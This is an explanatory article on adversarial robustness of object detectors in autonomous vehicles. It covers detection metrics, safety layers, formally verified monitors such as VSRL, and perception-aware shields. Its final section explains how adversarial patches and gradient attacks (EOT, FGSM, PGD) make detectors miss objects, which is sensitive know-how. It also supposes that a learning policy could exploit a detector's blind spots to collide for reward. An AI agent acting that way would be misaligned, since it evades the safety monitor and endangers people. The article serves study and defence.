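# Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors in Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems

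## What an object detector reports and how a safety layer uses it

An object detector is a model that takes sensor data and returns a list of objects, each with a class (such as "pedestrian"), a position (usually a box) and a confidence score. Self-driving cars, drones and mobile robots run one many times a second and plan their movements around the result. Current detectors are neural networks trained on labelled examples, and they can fail on scenes unlike those examples. An attacker who understands how a detector responds can also design a pattern, such as a printed sticker, that makes it miss a real object or report one that is not there. Adversarial robustness is a detector's ability to keep its list correct when someone deliberately tries to corrupt it.

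A safety layer is a component, separate from the main driving or control policy, that checks proposed actions and blocks or replaces unsafe ones, for instance by braking. If its information about obstacles comes from an object detector, it can protect only against the obstacles the detector reports.

### From a camera frame to a list of objects

When a forward-facing camera captures a pedestrian crossing the road, a YOLO (You Only Look Once) detector divides the frame into a grid of cells and predicts boxes and scores for every cell in a single pass through the network. The YOLO family dates from 2016, and *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version from Ultralytics, the company that develops one branch of the family. In its dense mode, YOLO26 produces 8,400 candidate boxes per image, whether the street is full or empty. Each candidate has four numbers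 that define the box and one score per class.

A distant object can appear smaller in the image than the detector's finest grid spacing. In earlier YOLO versions, such an object could fall between grid points during training, and the network then learned nothing from it. YOLO26 enlarges the object's box when assigning grid points, so even the smallest labelled pedestrian contributes to training.

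Most of the 8,400 candidates are background, and the confidence score separates them from objects. The robotics text *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the original YOLO formula for this score, which multiplies the probability that the box holds any object, the probability of the class given an object, and the expected overlap between the predicted and true boxes. The true box is unknown on the road, so the network outputs a learned estimate of that product. Detections with a score of 0.9 are not guaranteed to be right nine times in ten.

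The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Suppose two candidate boxes both land on the pedestrian. Each is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and one is shifted 20 pixels sideways from the other. They share 80 × 200 = 16,000 pixels and together cover 24,000, so their IoU is 0.67.

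The software turns candidate boxes into a final list in two steps. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a defence for driving systems, uses typical settings for both. The software first deletes every box with a confidence below 0.3. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes any box of the same class that overlaps it with an IoU above 0.4, and repeats with the next-highest-scoring box that remains. This correctly removes the duplicate, which has an IoU of 0.67. But if a second pedestrian stands half behind the first, with a box of the same size 40 pixels to the side, the IoU is 12,000 / 28,000 = 0.43, and NMS deletes one of the boxes even though each marks a real person.

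YOLO26 also has a mode without NMS, which uses a part of the network trained to give one box per object. This mode returns at most 300 boxes and is slightly less accurate than the dense mode. Some hardware does not support the sorting operation it needs. The export software then switches to the dense mode automatically, so a developer could test one mode and deploy the other.

### Kinds of detector

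YOLO is a one-stage detector, which means it predicts classes and boxes directly across the whole image. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that may hold an object, then classify each region and refine its box. Two-stage detectors were historically slower and somewhat more accurate, but the gap has narrowed considerably, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). Transformer detectors, beginning with DETR, use a fixed set of learned queries. The survey *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) explains that they need no NMS because training matches each real object to exactly one query.

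The sensor has a larger effect on how useful the output is. A camera detector must infer distance from pixels. LiDAR measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points. PointPillars, a widely used LiDAR detector, sorts these points into vertical columns so that an image-style network can process them. Fusion detectors such as BEVFusion combine data from both sensors in a shared view from above.

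### How researchers score a detector

Scoring a detector starts with matching its predicted boxes to hand-labelled ones. Under the standard rule, given in *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022), a box is a true positive (TP) if its class is right and its IoU with the labelled box exceeds a set threshold. Any other box is a false positive (FP), or false alarm, and any labelled object without a correct box is a false negative (FN), or miss. Precision is TP/(TP+FP), the share of reported objects that are real. Recall is TP/(TP+FN), the share of real objects that the detector reports.

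Both depend on the confidence threshold. Imagine a test set with four pedestrians, for which a detector returns five boxes:

| Confidence | Correct? | Precision down to here | Recall down to here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the detector finds two pedestrians and raises one false alarm. At 0.3, it finds a third pedestrian. At 0.2, it adds only another false alarm. No threshold recovers the fourth pedestrian, because the detector produced no box for that person.

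Average precision (AP) summarises the table by adding the precision at each step, weighted by the gain in recall: 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. On COCO, a standard collection of labelled everyday photographs, mAP also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The five sizes of YOLO26 score between 40.9 and 57.5 out of 100 on COCO. Because the strictest threshold rejects boxes that are only slightly off, a score of 57.5 does not mean that the model misses 42.5% of objects.

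The matching rule can change a detector's score considerably. The driving dataset nuScenes matches boxes by the distance between their centres. In *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022) ran nine detectors on the dataset's cars. With a limit of 4 metres, the camera detector FCOS had an AP of 0.804, compared with 0.889 for the best LiDAR detector. With a limit of half a metre, FCOS fell to 0.118 and the LiDAR detector only to 0.722. FCOS found most of the cars but often placed them more than half a metre off. These are older models, but the pattern is what one would expect from a camera, which does not measure distance.

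### Why mean average precision is a poor safety measure

Suppose one of the four pedestrians in the earlier example is standing in the lane and the other three are on a distant pavement. AP is 0.69 whether the detector misses the person in the lane or one of those on the pavement, if the scores are otherwise the same. Averaging over classes does not help, because objects are still not weighted by distance, speed or direction. A parked car far down the road and a pedestrian in front of the bumper each count as one object of their class.

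Ceccarelli and Montecchi make the point with two cars, one on a collision course and one driving away. Their remedy is to give every object a criticality between 0 and 1:

$$\kappa = 1-(1-\kappa_d)(1-\kappa_r)(1-\kappa_t)$$

Of the three terms, $\kappa_d$ is larger the nearer the object is now, $\kappa_r$ the closer it will pass, and $\kappa_t$ the sooner it will reach that closest point. Each falls to zero beyond a chosen limit. With a 20-metre limit on present distance, a car 30 metres away and driving off scores 0, while one on an exact collision course scores 1. Precision and recall then sum the objects' criticality instead of counting the objects. This changed the ranking of the nine detectors in 567 of 1,500 settings of the limits under the half-metre matching rule, and in 1,425 under the 4-metre rule. Many of the detectors that swapped places had nearly equal scores, and in one setting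 the new leader was ahead by 0.0008.

In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared detector scores with the collision rates of simulated vehicles using those detectors, and found that some metrics correlated more strongly with collision rates than others. The correlation was 0.699 for mAP and 0.806 for the nuScenes score, which gives half its weight to mAP and half to measures of box quality. It was 0.925 for their own score, which penalises a box that leaves part of the object uncovered or places its near side too far away. The last result should be treated with some caution because the team that designed the metric also ran the comparison.

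In a second experiment, they retrained SparseDrive, a network that learns detection and planning together, with an extra penalty for failing to cover the near side of objects. Its collision rate on nuScenes fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, while its ordinary detection score got slightly worse, from 52.43 to 51.46. A team choosing by detection score alone would have picked the version that collides more often.

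Other proposals weight objects by inverse distance or measure how much a detection error changes the planner's output; *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) covers both. None of these scores is enough to certify a vehicle. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) penalises missed objects in zones where a collision is possible, but cautions that prediction and planning matter just as much.

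### From the object list to the brakes

In a conventional autonomy pipeline, the detector first sends its list to a tracker, which links boxes across frames into objects with a history and a velocity. A prediction module estimates where each object will go, a planner chooses a path and speed, and a controller turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. Newer end-to-end systems train several of these stages as one network, often with detection as an intermediate step.

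The safety layer sits between the planner and the controller. On each cycle it takes the proposed action (say, hold 50 km/h) and the current obstacles, and checks whether the vehicle could still avoid them. If so, it passes the action to the controller; otherwise it substitutes a safer one, typically braking. It can get the obstacles from the same detector and tracker as the planner, or from its own perception channel, meaning a complete path from sensor to reported obstacles.

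A miss is the worst error for a safety layer that shares the planner's detector. If the detector misses an object in the lane, the planner proposes to drive on and the layer approves, because both use the same object list. The danger also depends on how long the miss lasts. At 50 km/h, a car covers about half a metre between frames of a 30-frame-per-second camera, and a tracker can carry an object across a short gap, but during a two-second miss the car travels about 28 metres.

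A false alarm has the opposite effect and makes the layer brake unnecessarily. Ceccarelli and Montecchi class this as a loss of reliability, meaning an interruption of service, and reserve "safety" for the avoidance of catastrophe. The distinction is less clear on a busy road, where sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. Designers can require several consecutive detections before the layer acts, which filters out flickering false alarms but delays the response to a real pedestrian by the same number of frames.

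The harm from a misplaced box depends on the direction of the error. If the real gap is 20 metres, a box that implies 23 makes the layer start braking three metres late, while one that implies 17 makes it brake early and the ride less comfortable. Liao and colleagues show two predicted boxes for a truck with the same IoU and position error, one too far away and one too near, and only the far one is dangerous. Such errors can be systematic. When they added roadside sensors to a vehicle's own camera, the ordinary score rose from 28.56 to 54.11, but it fell to 43.33 when the scoring penalised boxes placed beyond the real object. Formal safety rules handle misplacement by assuming a maximum position error, the perception error bound ε.

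### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning system produce a wrong output. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that any claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Without one, no experiment could refute the claim.

Attacks on object detectors are usually either hiding attacks, which make the detector miss a real object, or appearing attacks, which make it report an object that is not there. Attackers may also try to cause a wrong class or a displaced box. All of these attacks target a finished model in use, so the US standards body NIST (2025) calls them evasion attacks and distinguishes them from poisoning attacks, which tamper with a model during training.

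An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, which means having the complete model including its internal weights, to black-box, which means having none of this. A black-box attacker may still be able to submit images and observe the outputs, or can develop the attack on a similar public model and hope that it transfers. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds a grey-box category for partial knowledge. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume a white-box attacker, because designs leak and a defence that works against an attacker with full knowledge also works against one who knows less.

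A digital attack changes the pixel values that enter the model, so the attacker needs access to the data inside the vehicle. A physical attack changes the scene, for example with an adversarial patch, which is a printed or projected pattern optimised to work under varied light and viewing angles. In a typical physical threat model, described by Wu and colleagues, the attacker can attach patterns to stop signs, people and vehicles, or project them, but cannot alter the image stream. The stronger version of this attacker knows everything about the defence except the random numbers the defence generates while running.

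That stronger version is an adaptive attacker, who designs the attack with knowledge of the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around all thirteen published defences they examined, even though the inventors of most of them had already tried to test them adaptively. Testing a defence only against attacks that predate it provides very little evidence that it is robust.

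### Worst cases and rare cases

An ordinary test estimates a detector's average error over typical images. An adversarial test asks about the worst image within the attacker's reach. Carlini and colleagues write the second quantity as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\,:\,D(x,x')<r} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ the correct answer, $f$ the model and $L$ a measure of its error. The attacker may replace $x$ with any $x'$ that differs from it by less than a budget $r$. Researchers usually can't compute the maximum error exactly, so they approximate it by attacking the model, and a failed attack may mean only that the attack was weak.

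The two tests can give opposite results. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, while an attacker who searches for it may find it in an afternoon. Finding the fault this way does not show how often it would occur naturally. A one-in-a-billion failure may be tolerable in a vehicle that nobody attacks, but its natural frequency is irrelevant when an attacker supplies the failing input. Carlini and colleagues doubt that many people have a financial motive to make self-driving cars crash, but they offer worst-case testing as a reason to study attacks even where no attacker is likely.

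That argument applies only to changes covered by the threat model. If a detector withstands every possible sticker on a stop sign, that is good evidence that it can handle dirt, scratches and graffiti on stop signs, but almost no evidence that it can handle an overturned lorry or a pedestrian carrying a mattress, because stickers on a stop sign can't produce either scene.

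## How a safety proof comes to depend on the detector

Engineers can prove that a braking rule prevents collisions, provided the rule always receives the correct distance to the obstacle. If an object detector supplies that distance, the guarantee holds only while the detector is right. This dependence is easy to trace in Verifiably Safe Reinforcement Learning (VSRL), which Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) presented in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, a policy (the program that chooses actions) improves by trial and error, which normally involves many unsafe actions. VSRL aims to block unsafe actions from the first step of training.

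Other methods of the time, such as the monitor in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020), checked actions against the true state of the environment, taken from the simulator. Hunt and colleagues wanted a method that starts from images, as a real robot must, so they used a detector to supply the monitor's input.

### Checking each action

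The detector, written ψ, is a small network that divides the image into a coarse grid. For each grid point and object class, it estimates the probability that an object of that class is centred there. A point becomes a detection if its probability is at least 0.5 and no neighbouring point scores higher. The output is a list of classes and centre points. Hunt and colleagues trained ψ on one picture of each safety-relevant object, pasted at random positions and angles onto a single background.

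The monitor, written φ, takes a list of positions and a proposed action and returns "safe" or "unsafe". An engineer builds it before training starts, first describing the vehicle's motion, its permitted control choices and the safety property in differential dynamic logic, a language for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous movement. The theorem prover KeYmaera X then checks a proof that the permitted choices preserve the property forever.

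During training, each step runs as follows:

1. The policy looks at the image *s* and proposes an action *a*.
2. The detector turns *s* into a list of positions, ψ(*s*).
3. The monitor checks *a* against ψ(*s*).
4. If *a* passes, the agent executes it. Otherwise the algorithm picks a replacement at random from the actions that pass.

The detector only needs to find the objects that matter for safety. The policy still receives the whole image, so it can pursue rewards attached to objects that the detector was never trained to find.

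### The braking rule

The simplest monitor in the paper keeps a vehicle from hitting a fixed obstacle straight ahead. Let *d* be the reported distance to the obstacle, *v* the current speed, *a* the proposed acceleration, *B* the strongest available braking and *T* the longest time until the next check. In the worst case, the vehicle holds *a* for the whole interval *T* and only then brakes at *B*.

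During the interval it travels $vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2$ and reaches speed $v + aT$. Braking to a stop from there takes another $(v+aT)^2/2B$. The two distances together must be less than the reported gap, minus the perception error bound ε in case the obstacle is nearer than it seems:

$$vT+\tfrac{1}{2}aT^2+\frac{(v+aT)^2}{2B} < d-\varepsilon$$

Multiplying by 2*B* and collecting terms gives the rule that the monitor applies:

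$$2B(d-\varepsilon) > v^2+(a+B)(aT^2+2Tv)$$

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h), can brake at 5 m/s², and is checked every 0.1 seconds. If the proposed action is to hold its speed, then *a* = 0, the right-hand side is 100 + 5 × 2 = 110, and the left-hand side is 10(*d* − ε). The reported gap must therefore exceed 11 metres plus ε, which allows 1 metre for the distance covered before the next check and 10 metres for braking. The threshold would be 11.4 metres plus ε for accelerating at 2 m/s², and 10 metres plus ε for full braking.

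*Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2020) gives an earlier rule for a car approaching a stop sign. The rule takes the sign's position as known, so it makes no allowance for perception error. VSRL's version is the same except that it subtracts ε from the gap.

The size of the margin depends on what the detector has to locate. When a car measures distance from its own bumper, only the obstacle's position is uncertain. If the detector also has to find the vehicle in the image, as in VSRL's test environments, the errors in the two positions can add up. This is presumably why the paper's example assumes an error of only ε/2.

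### What the theorems assume and prove

Hunt and colleagues make four assumptions:

1. The detector extracts the position of every safety-relevant object to within ε, and the designer knows an upper limit on the number of objects.
2. The starting state is safe, and every state that the system reaches through safe actions offers at least one further safe action.
3. The equations of motion are accurate enough to include whatever actually happens next.
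4. The abstract description of the controller covers everything the agent can do.

Under these assumptions, every state along the agent's path is safe (Theorem 1). The proof is by induction and uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, implies safety and remains true after every permitted step. In the braking example, the invariant is that the reported gap minus ε exceeds the braking distance. Any action the rule permits leaves enough room to brake at the next check, so the invariant still holds then.

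The conclusion, however, is that safe(ψ(*s*)) holds, which is a statement about the reported positions. The proof in the paper's appendix doesn't use the error bound. Applying the conclusion to the true positions takes a further step. In the braking example, the proof shows that the reported gap always stays above ε. If the true gap is never more than ε smaller than the reported one, it stays above zero and the vehicle doesn't hit anything. Only Assumption 1 supports that step, and the computer-checked proof doesn't test it.

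Theorem 2 states that if the learning algorithm would find the highest-reward policy without the monitor, then with the monitor it finds the highest-reward safe policy. The proof assumes a checker that labels every action correctly, but the checker in the running system relies on the detector ψ. If ψ consistently misses one kind of obstacle, the checker labels driving into it as safe. If doing so earns reward, the policy could learn to seek out those obstacles, because it receives the full image and can recognise them even though ψ can't.

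### Results in four environments

Hunt and colleagues compared VSRL, which uses the learning algorithm PPO with a monitor, to PPO without one. The figures are medians over at least four runs, and the counts of unsafe actions cover all of training.

| Environment | Unsafe behaviour | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, VSRL | Final reward, PPO | Final reward, VSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XO (collect Xs, avoid Os) | Touching an O | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
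| Adaptive cruise control | Hitting the leading car or falling too far behind | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Goal finding | Hitting an obstacle | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Pointmesses | Hitting an obstacle | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

In the pointmesses environment, the agent earns reward for clearing up messes. Hitting an obstacle replaces it with new messes, which gives the agent an incentive to collide. VSRL avoided every such collision and still ended with slightly more reward than PPO.

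These are good results for the monitor but a weak test of the detector, because an error bound is about as easy to satisfy in these environments as it could be. The environments are simple two-dimensional drawings in which every object has a constant size, and the detector was trained on pictures of those same objects.

### Why no error bound covers a miss

The braking rule needs a value for *d*. VSRL checks its constraints against each hazard in the detector's list, so if the detector misses the only hazard, there is nothing to check and every action passes. Raising ε doesn't help, because it bounds the distance between a reported position and the true one, and a missed object has no reported position. With ε at 50 metres, the car in the example would not hold its speed within 61 metres of any reported obstacle, but it would still drive at full speed into one the detector missed.

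Theorem 1 remains true when the detector misses a safety-relevant object, but it no longer applies, because Assumption 1 requires a position for *every* such object. Assumption 1 therefore contains two requirements of very different difficulty. Reported positions must be accurate to within ε, and the detector must have perfect recall. The symbol ε makes the second requirement easy to overlook.

The upper limit on the number of objects doesn't reveal a miss either, because a list that is one object short is still within the limit. An exact count would be more useful. The cruise-control environment always has one leading car, so a monitor could trigger braking when that car is missing from the list. On a public road, nobody knows the count in advance. Perception Simplex, a safety design for vehicles, instead uses a separate perception channel to look for the missing obstacle.

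Even a brief miss can cause a collision. Suppose the car in the example is travelling at a constant 10 m/s and the detector loses the obstacle at 12 metres, then finds it again at 8. The gap lasts 0.4 seconds, or four checks. The car needs 10 metres to stop under full braking, so it hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s even if it brakes as soon as the detector finds the obstacle again. A tracker might have kept a record of the obstacle during the gap, but VSRL's monitor uses only the current image.

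### Are the assumptions mild?

Hunt and colleagues call their four assumptions "mild and reasonable" for most practical systems. That seems fair for their test environments, but on a road Assumption 1 is the main problem, because no detector described in the literature so far finds every pedestrian.

Even ordinary detector noise can lead the monitor to reject every action. Let ε be half a metre, and suppose the detector reports a gap of 11.6 metres when the true gap is 11.1. The monitor lets the car hold its speed, because 11.6 exceeds the required 11.5. A tenth of a second later the true gap is 10.1 metres and the detector reports 9.6, again within its permitted error. The monitor now rejects every action, including full braking, because 9.6 minus 0.5 is less than the 10 metres that braking takes. The car can still stop, with 10 centimetres to spare.

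Assumption 1 held throughout this example, but the assumption about motion failed. Hunt and colleagues state that assumption in terms of reported positions, and the reported gap shrank by 2 metres while the car moved only 1 metre. The algorithm then has no safe action to choose from. A designer can fix this by adding full braking as the default, which the published algorithm does not include.

An attacker makes the bound much harder to justify. Statistical methods can estimate ε from labelled images, but the estimate applies to images like those in the sample, and an attacker chooses images unlike them. If an attack makes an obstacle at 9 metres appear to be at 12, the car with a half-metre bound may hold its speed even though it can no longer stop in time. A bound of 3 metres would cover that attack, but the car would then have to keep a 14-metre gap in normal driving. No bound covers a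 hiding attack, for the reason already given. An appearing attack can put a phantom obstacle so close that no action passes, which violates Assumption 2.

The detector can also fail without an attacker when it encounters an unfamiliar object. VSRL's detector has one output map for each class on the designer's list, so an overturned lorry that fits none of those classes has no map of its own. The detector might still report it as something else, such as a car, and the monitor would then work as intended. But the assumptions don't make that likely, and the designer can't measure the position error for a kind of object that is absent from the test data.

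Hunt and colleagues do caution that absolute safety with untrusted perception is "epistemologically challenging", and add that their constraints at least allow for a kind of noise that is common in detectors. They end by recommending that future work apply tools from adversarial robustness to the detectors. Fulton and colleagues, all four of whom co-wrote the VSRL paper, are more direct. They list three assumptions of formal verification that break down in real autonomous systems. The first, which is very close to Assumption 1, is that the controller already knows where every relevant obstacle is, to within a bounded error. They also acknowledge that FOSSIL, their related system that finds objects by matching image templates, has no method for making its vision component robust.

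Fulton and colleagues suggest checking properties that hold over time, such as object permanence. For example, a car that is 12 metres ahead in one frame should not vanish in the next. Such a check might catch an obstacle that disappears, but not one that the detector never reported. Fulton and Platzer's earlier work on safe reinforcement learning included a second monitor that compared the system's actual behaviour with the motion model, but VSRL leaves this monitor out.

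### Shields that allow for perception error

Some recent proofs still exclude perception. In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Ishii (2026) applied the same logic and theorem prover to Autoware, an open-source driving platform that runs on real vehicles. The proof covers the part that follows a planned path. Monitoring in simulation showed that the software came within about 0.2 to 0.4 metres of its targets. This is solid evidence about steering and speed control, but the planned path depends on Autoware's perception software, which the proof does not cover.

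Other researchers have tried to account for perception error in the safety layer. Much of this work uses shields, which restrict the available actions as VSRL's monitor does, or safety filters, which change a command as little as possible to keep the system safe. Many filters use a control barrier function, a formula that is positive in safe states and limits how fast the system may approach the boundary of those states. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), such a filter needs correct optimisation, fresh state estimates with justified uncertainty bounds, corrective actions that are physically possible, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails.

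A filter can reduce collisions considerably even if its bounds have not been justified. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests one on a simulated robot arm, using a learned segmentation model to locate the obstacles at every step. Across twelve test conditions, 48.5% to 95% of runs without the filter ended in a collision with an obstacle, compared with 6.5% to 45.5% of runs with it. Perception errors do not explain all of the remaining collisions, because a comparison filter that received the true shape and position of a stationary obstacle still had collisions in 4% to 32% of runs in the easiest setting. Both filters protect only the gripper end of the arm, so the rest of the arm can still hit things.

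#### From one position to a set of possibilities

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, replaced the single estimate with a set. Their example is an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centreline of a taxiway, simulated with a small wheeled robot. The perception network returns every position and heading it can't rule out at a chosen confidence level, say 95%, and the shield allows an action only if it is safe for all of them. Raising the confidence level makes the sets larger and failures rarer, but more often leaves the aircraft with no permitted action.

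The 95% figure requires calibration images that resemble those the aircraft captures in use. Scarbro and colleagues collected theirs without the shield, but the shield changes where the aircraft goes. They therefore left a safety guarantee for the complete system to future work.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) obtains such a guarantee for small, simplified models. It uses labelled data to compute, for each true state, a range for how often the network gives each possible answer. The shield combines these ranges with the history of observations to find the lowest probability, consistent with the data, that a proposed action is safe. It blocks the action if that probability is below a threshold β. In a two-state example from the paper, an action is safe only in state 1, and the probability of state 1 is between 0.54 and 0.87. With a threshold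 of 0.6, the shield blocks the action because 0.54 is below the threshold.

If every permitted action keeps a safe system safe with probability at least γ, the chance of staying safe for *H* steps is at least (βγ)^*H*. This holds with confidence λ, the probability that the ranges contain the true error rates. With β = 0.95 and γ = 1, the bound falls to 36% after 20 steps. In 20-step taxiing simulations, the shield's lowest failure rate was 25.5%, and another 21.5% of runs got stuck. A simpler shield that used single estimates of the error rates failed in 35.5% of runs and got stuck in 15.5%. The full calculation was practical for models with 16 and 50 states, but not for those with 82 and 344.

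Scarbro and Mangal also tested "adversarial" perception, and the failure rate rose to 27%. The adversary in that test chooses the worst error rates within the ranges learned from data, but an attacker with an adversarial patch is not limited to those ranges.

In principle, this approach can represent a miss by treating an empty list as a possible output with its own error rate. But misses tend to persist from frame to frame. Suppose an obstacle is as likely to be present as not, and the data show that the detector misses it in at most 10% of frames. If the detector never raises false alarms, five empty frames in a row reduce the calculated probability of an obstacle to about 1 in 100,000. That figure is correct if the misses are independent. If a patch or an odd viewing angle causes all five, the shield assigns almost no probability to an obstacle that is there.

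#### Attacks and changing numbers of objects

*Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) gives guarantees for a filter that receives deliberately falsified measurements. The guarantees rest on two alternative assumptions about observability, meaning whether the measurements are enough to determine the system's state. That state is a fixed set of variables, but a hiding attack on a detector removes an object from a list whose correct length is not available to the filter.

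*Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets* by Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) presents a safety filter for an unknown number of objects. Earlier filters that handled uncertain objects assumed a known, fixed number of them. The new filter represents the surroundings by thousands of weighted points, and the total weight in any region is the expected number of objects there. To keep the probability that at least one object is in the danger zone below 5%, the filter keeps the total weight in that zone below 0.051.

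In 100 simulated runs with obstacles moving head-on towards the robot, the robot never collided when using this filter, but collided in 24 runs when using a filter that ignored the obstacles' motion. In a tank, the filter also steered a sonar-equipped underwater robot away from obstacles while an operator drove it towards them.

However, the 5% is a probability under the filter's estimate of the scene, and Han and colleagues leave the mismatch between that estimate and the real scene to future work. They also point out that a previously unseen object can come into view already inside the danger zone, and that generally no control input can make up for it then.

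## How attacks make a detector miss, invent or misplace objects

An attacker can hide a pedestrian with a pattern that lowers the detector's confidence for that person below the reporting threshold. An attacker who has the model can find such a pattern automatically by computing gradients, which show how the confidence score would respond to a change in each pixel. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the network's weights, but the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels.

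### The search for a patch

If *x* is an image of the scene and *p* is the patch, the image with the patch in place is

$$x' = (1-m_t)\odot x + m_t\odot t(p)$$

The transformation *t* resizes, tilts and relights the patch to match a particular camera position and lighting condition. The mask $m_t$ is 1 for pixels that the transformed patch covers and 0 everywhere else, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The patch therefore replaces the pixels under it and leaves the rest of the image unchanged.

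The attacker also needs a loss, a number that falls as the attack improves. For a hiding attack, this can be the highest confidence among the candidate boxes on the target:

$$L_{\text{hide}}(x') = \max_{i\in C}\, s_i(x')$$

Here *C* is the set of those candidates and $s_i$ is the confidence of candidate *i*. The loss uses the maximum because every candidate has to fall below the threshold. If a patch suppresses only the best box on a pedestrian, NMS no longer deletes the second-best box, and the detector outputs that one instead.

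A patch tuned to one photograph may stop working once the car has moved a few metres. Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with this by minimising the average loss over many scenes and viewing conditions:

$$p^* = \arg\min_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;t\sim T}\big[L_{\text{hide}}(x')\big]$$

*T* is the range of angles, distances and lighting that the attacker expects, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that range, estimated from random samples. Nguyen and colleagues describe two penalties that attackers can add for printed patches, one for colours that a printer can't reproduce and one for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which a camera may not capture well.

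A patch can have a low average and still fail under some conditions in *T*. For example, it could hide a stop sign at 20 metres but not at 10. The simulated conditions may also differ from those on a real street, a problem that Nguyen and colleagues consider unsolved.

### From a lower score to a missing object

Suppose a detector reports only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.3, and a distant pedestrian has three candidate boxes with scores of 0.42, 0.36 and 0.31. A patch that lowers each score by 0.13 leaves 0.29, 0.23 and 0.18, so the detector misses the pedestrian. The same drop would take a nearby car from 0.93 to 0.80, and the detector would still report it.

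This may be one reason small objects are easier to attack. When Nguyen and colleagues attacked one version of Faster R-CNN with images designed to fool other detectors, its mAP fell by 33% for small objects and 21% for large ones.

Attackers with access to the image data can also spread tiny changes over the whole picture. To a first approximation, a score *s* responds to changes in the image's colour values $x_j$ as follows:

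$$s(x') \approx s(x) + \sum_j \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_j}\,(x'_j - x_j)$$

If each value can change by at most *r*, the largest possible drop in the score *s* is $r\sum_j |\partial s/\partial x_j|$. The attacker achieves it by moving every value by *r* in whichever direction lowers the score. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step (Yan and Yin, 2025, *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*). Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recalculating the gradient each time and keeping the total change to each value within *r*.

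An image of 416 by 416 pixels has about 519,000 colour values. If each one shifted the score by a ten-millionth per intensity level, changing every value by eight levels out of 255, in whichever direction lowers the score, would reduce it by 0.42. If the directions were random, the changes would mostly cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.0006.

Real detectors show a similar contrast, though they aren't linear. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, random noise of up to ten levels lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN by 6% and that of YOLOv3 by 3%. TOG, a gradient attack with the same limit and ten steps, lowered the two scores by 56% and 60%.

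### Proposed reasons for the weakness

One explanation is that ordinary training never covers the worst case. It minimises the average error over the training images, so it does not penalise a terrible response to a pattern that never occurs in them. Adversarial training instead minimises the error on the worst image within a budget, and Yan and Yin count it among the effective defences, which supports this explanation. The gap between noise and TOG shows that average and worst-case behaviour differ greatly, but not that training alone is responsible.

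Detectors evidently use an object's surroundings as well as the object itself. Some of the attacks in Nguyen and colleagues' survey change only the background. Another also alters the labels of "helper" objects that usually appear alongside the target, which makes the attack more likely to succeed.

The idea that detectors rely too heavily on surface texture is closer to conjecture. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared an optimised patch with a patch of random noise covering the same area of the object. YOLOv5 scored an mAP of 60.10 with the noise patch and 23.61 with the optimised one, so disrupting the texture does not by itself explain the optimised patch's effect. Reliance on texture might still explain why the right pattern can outweigh an object's shape, but this comparison can't show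 whether it does.

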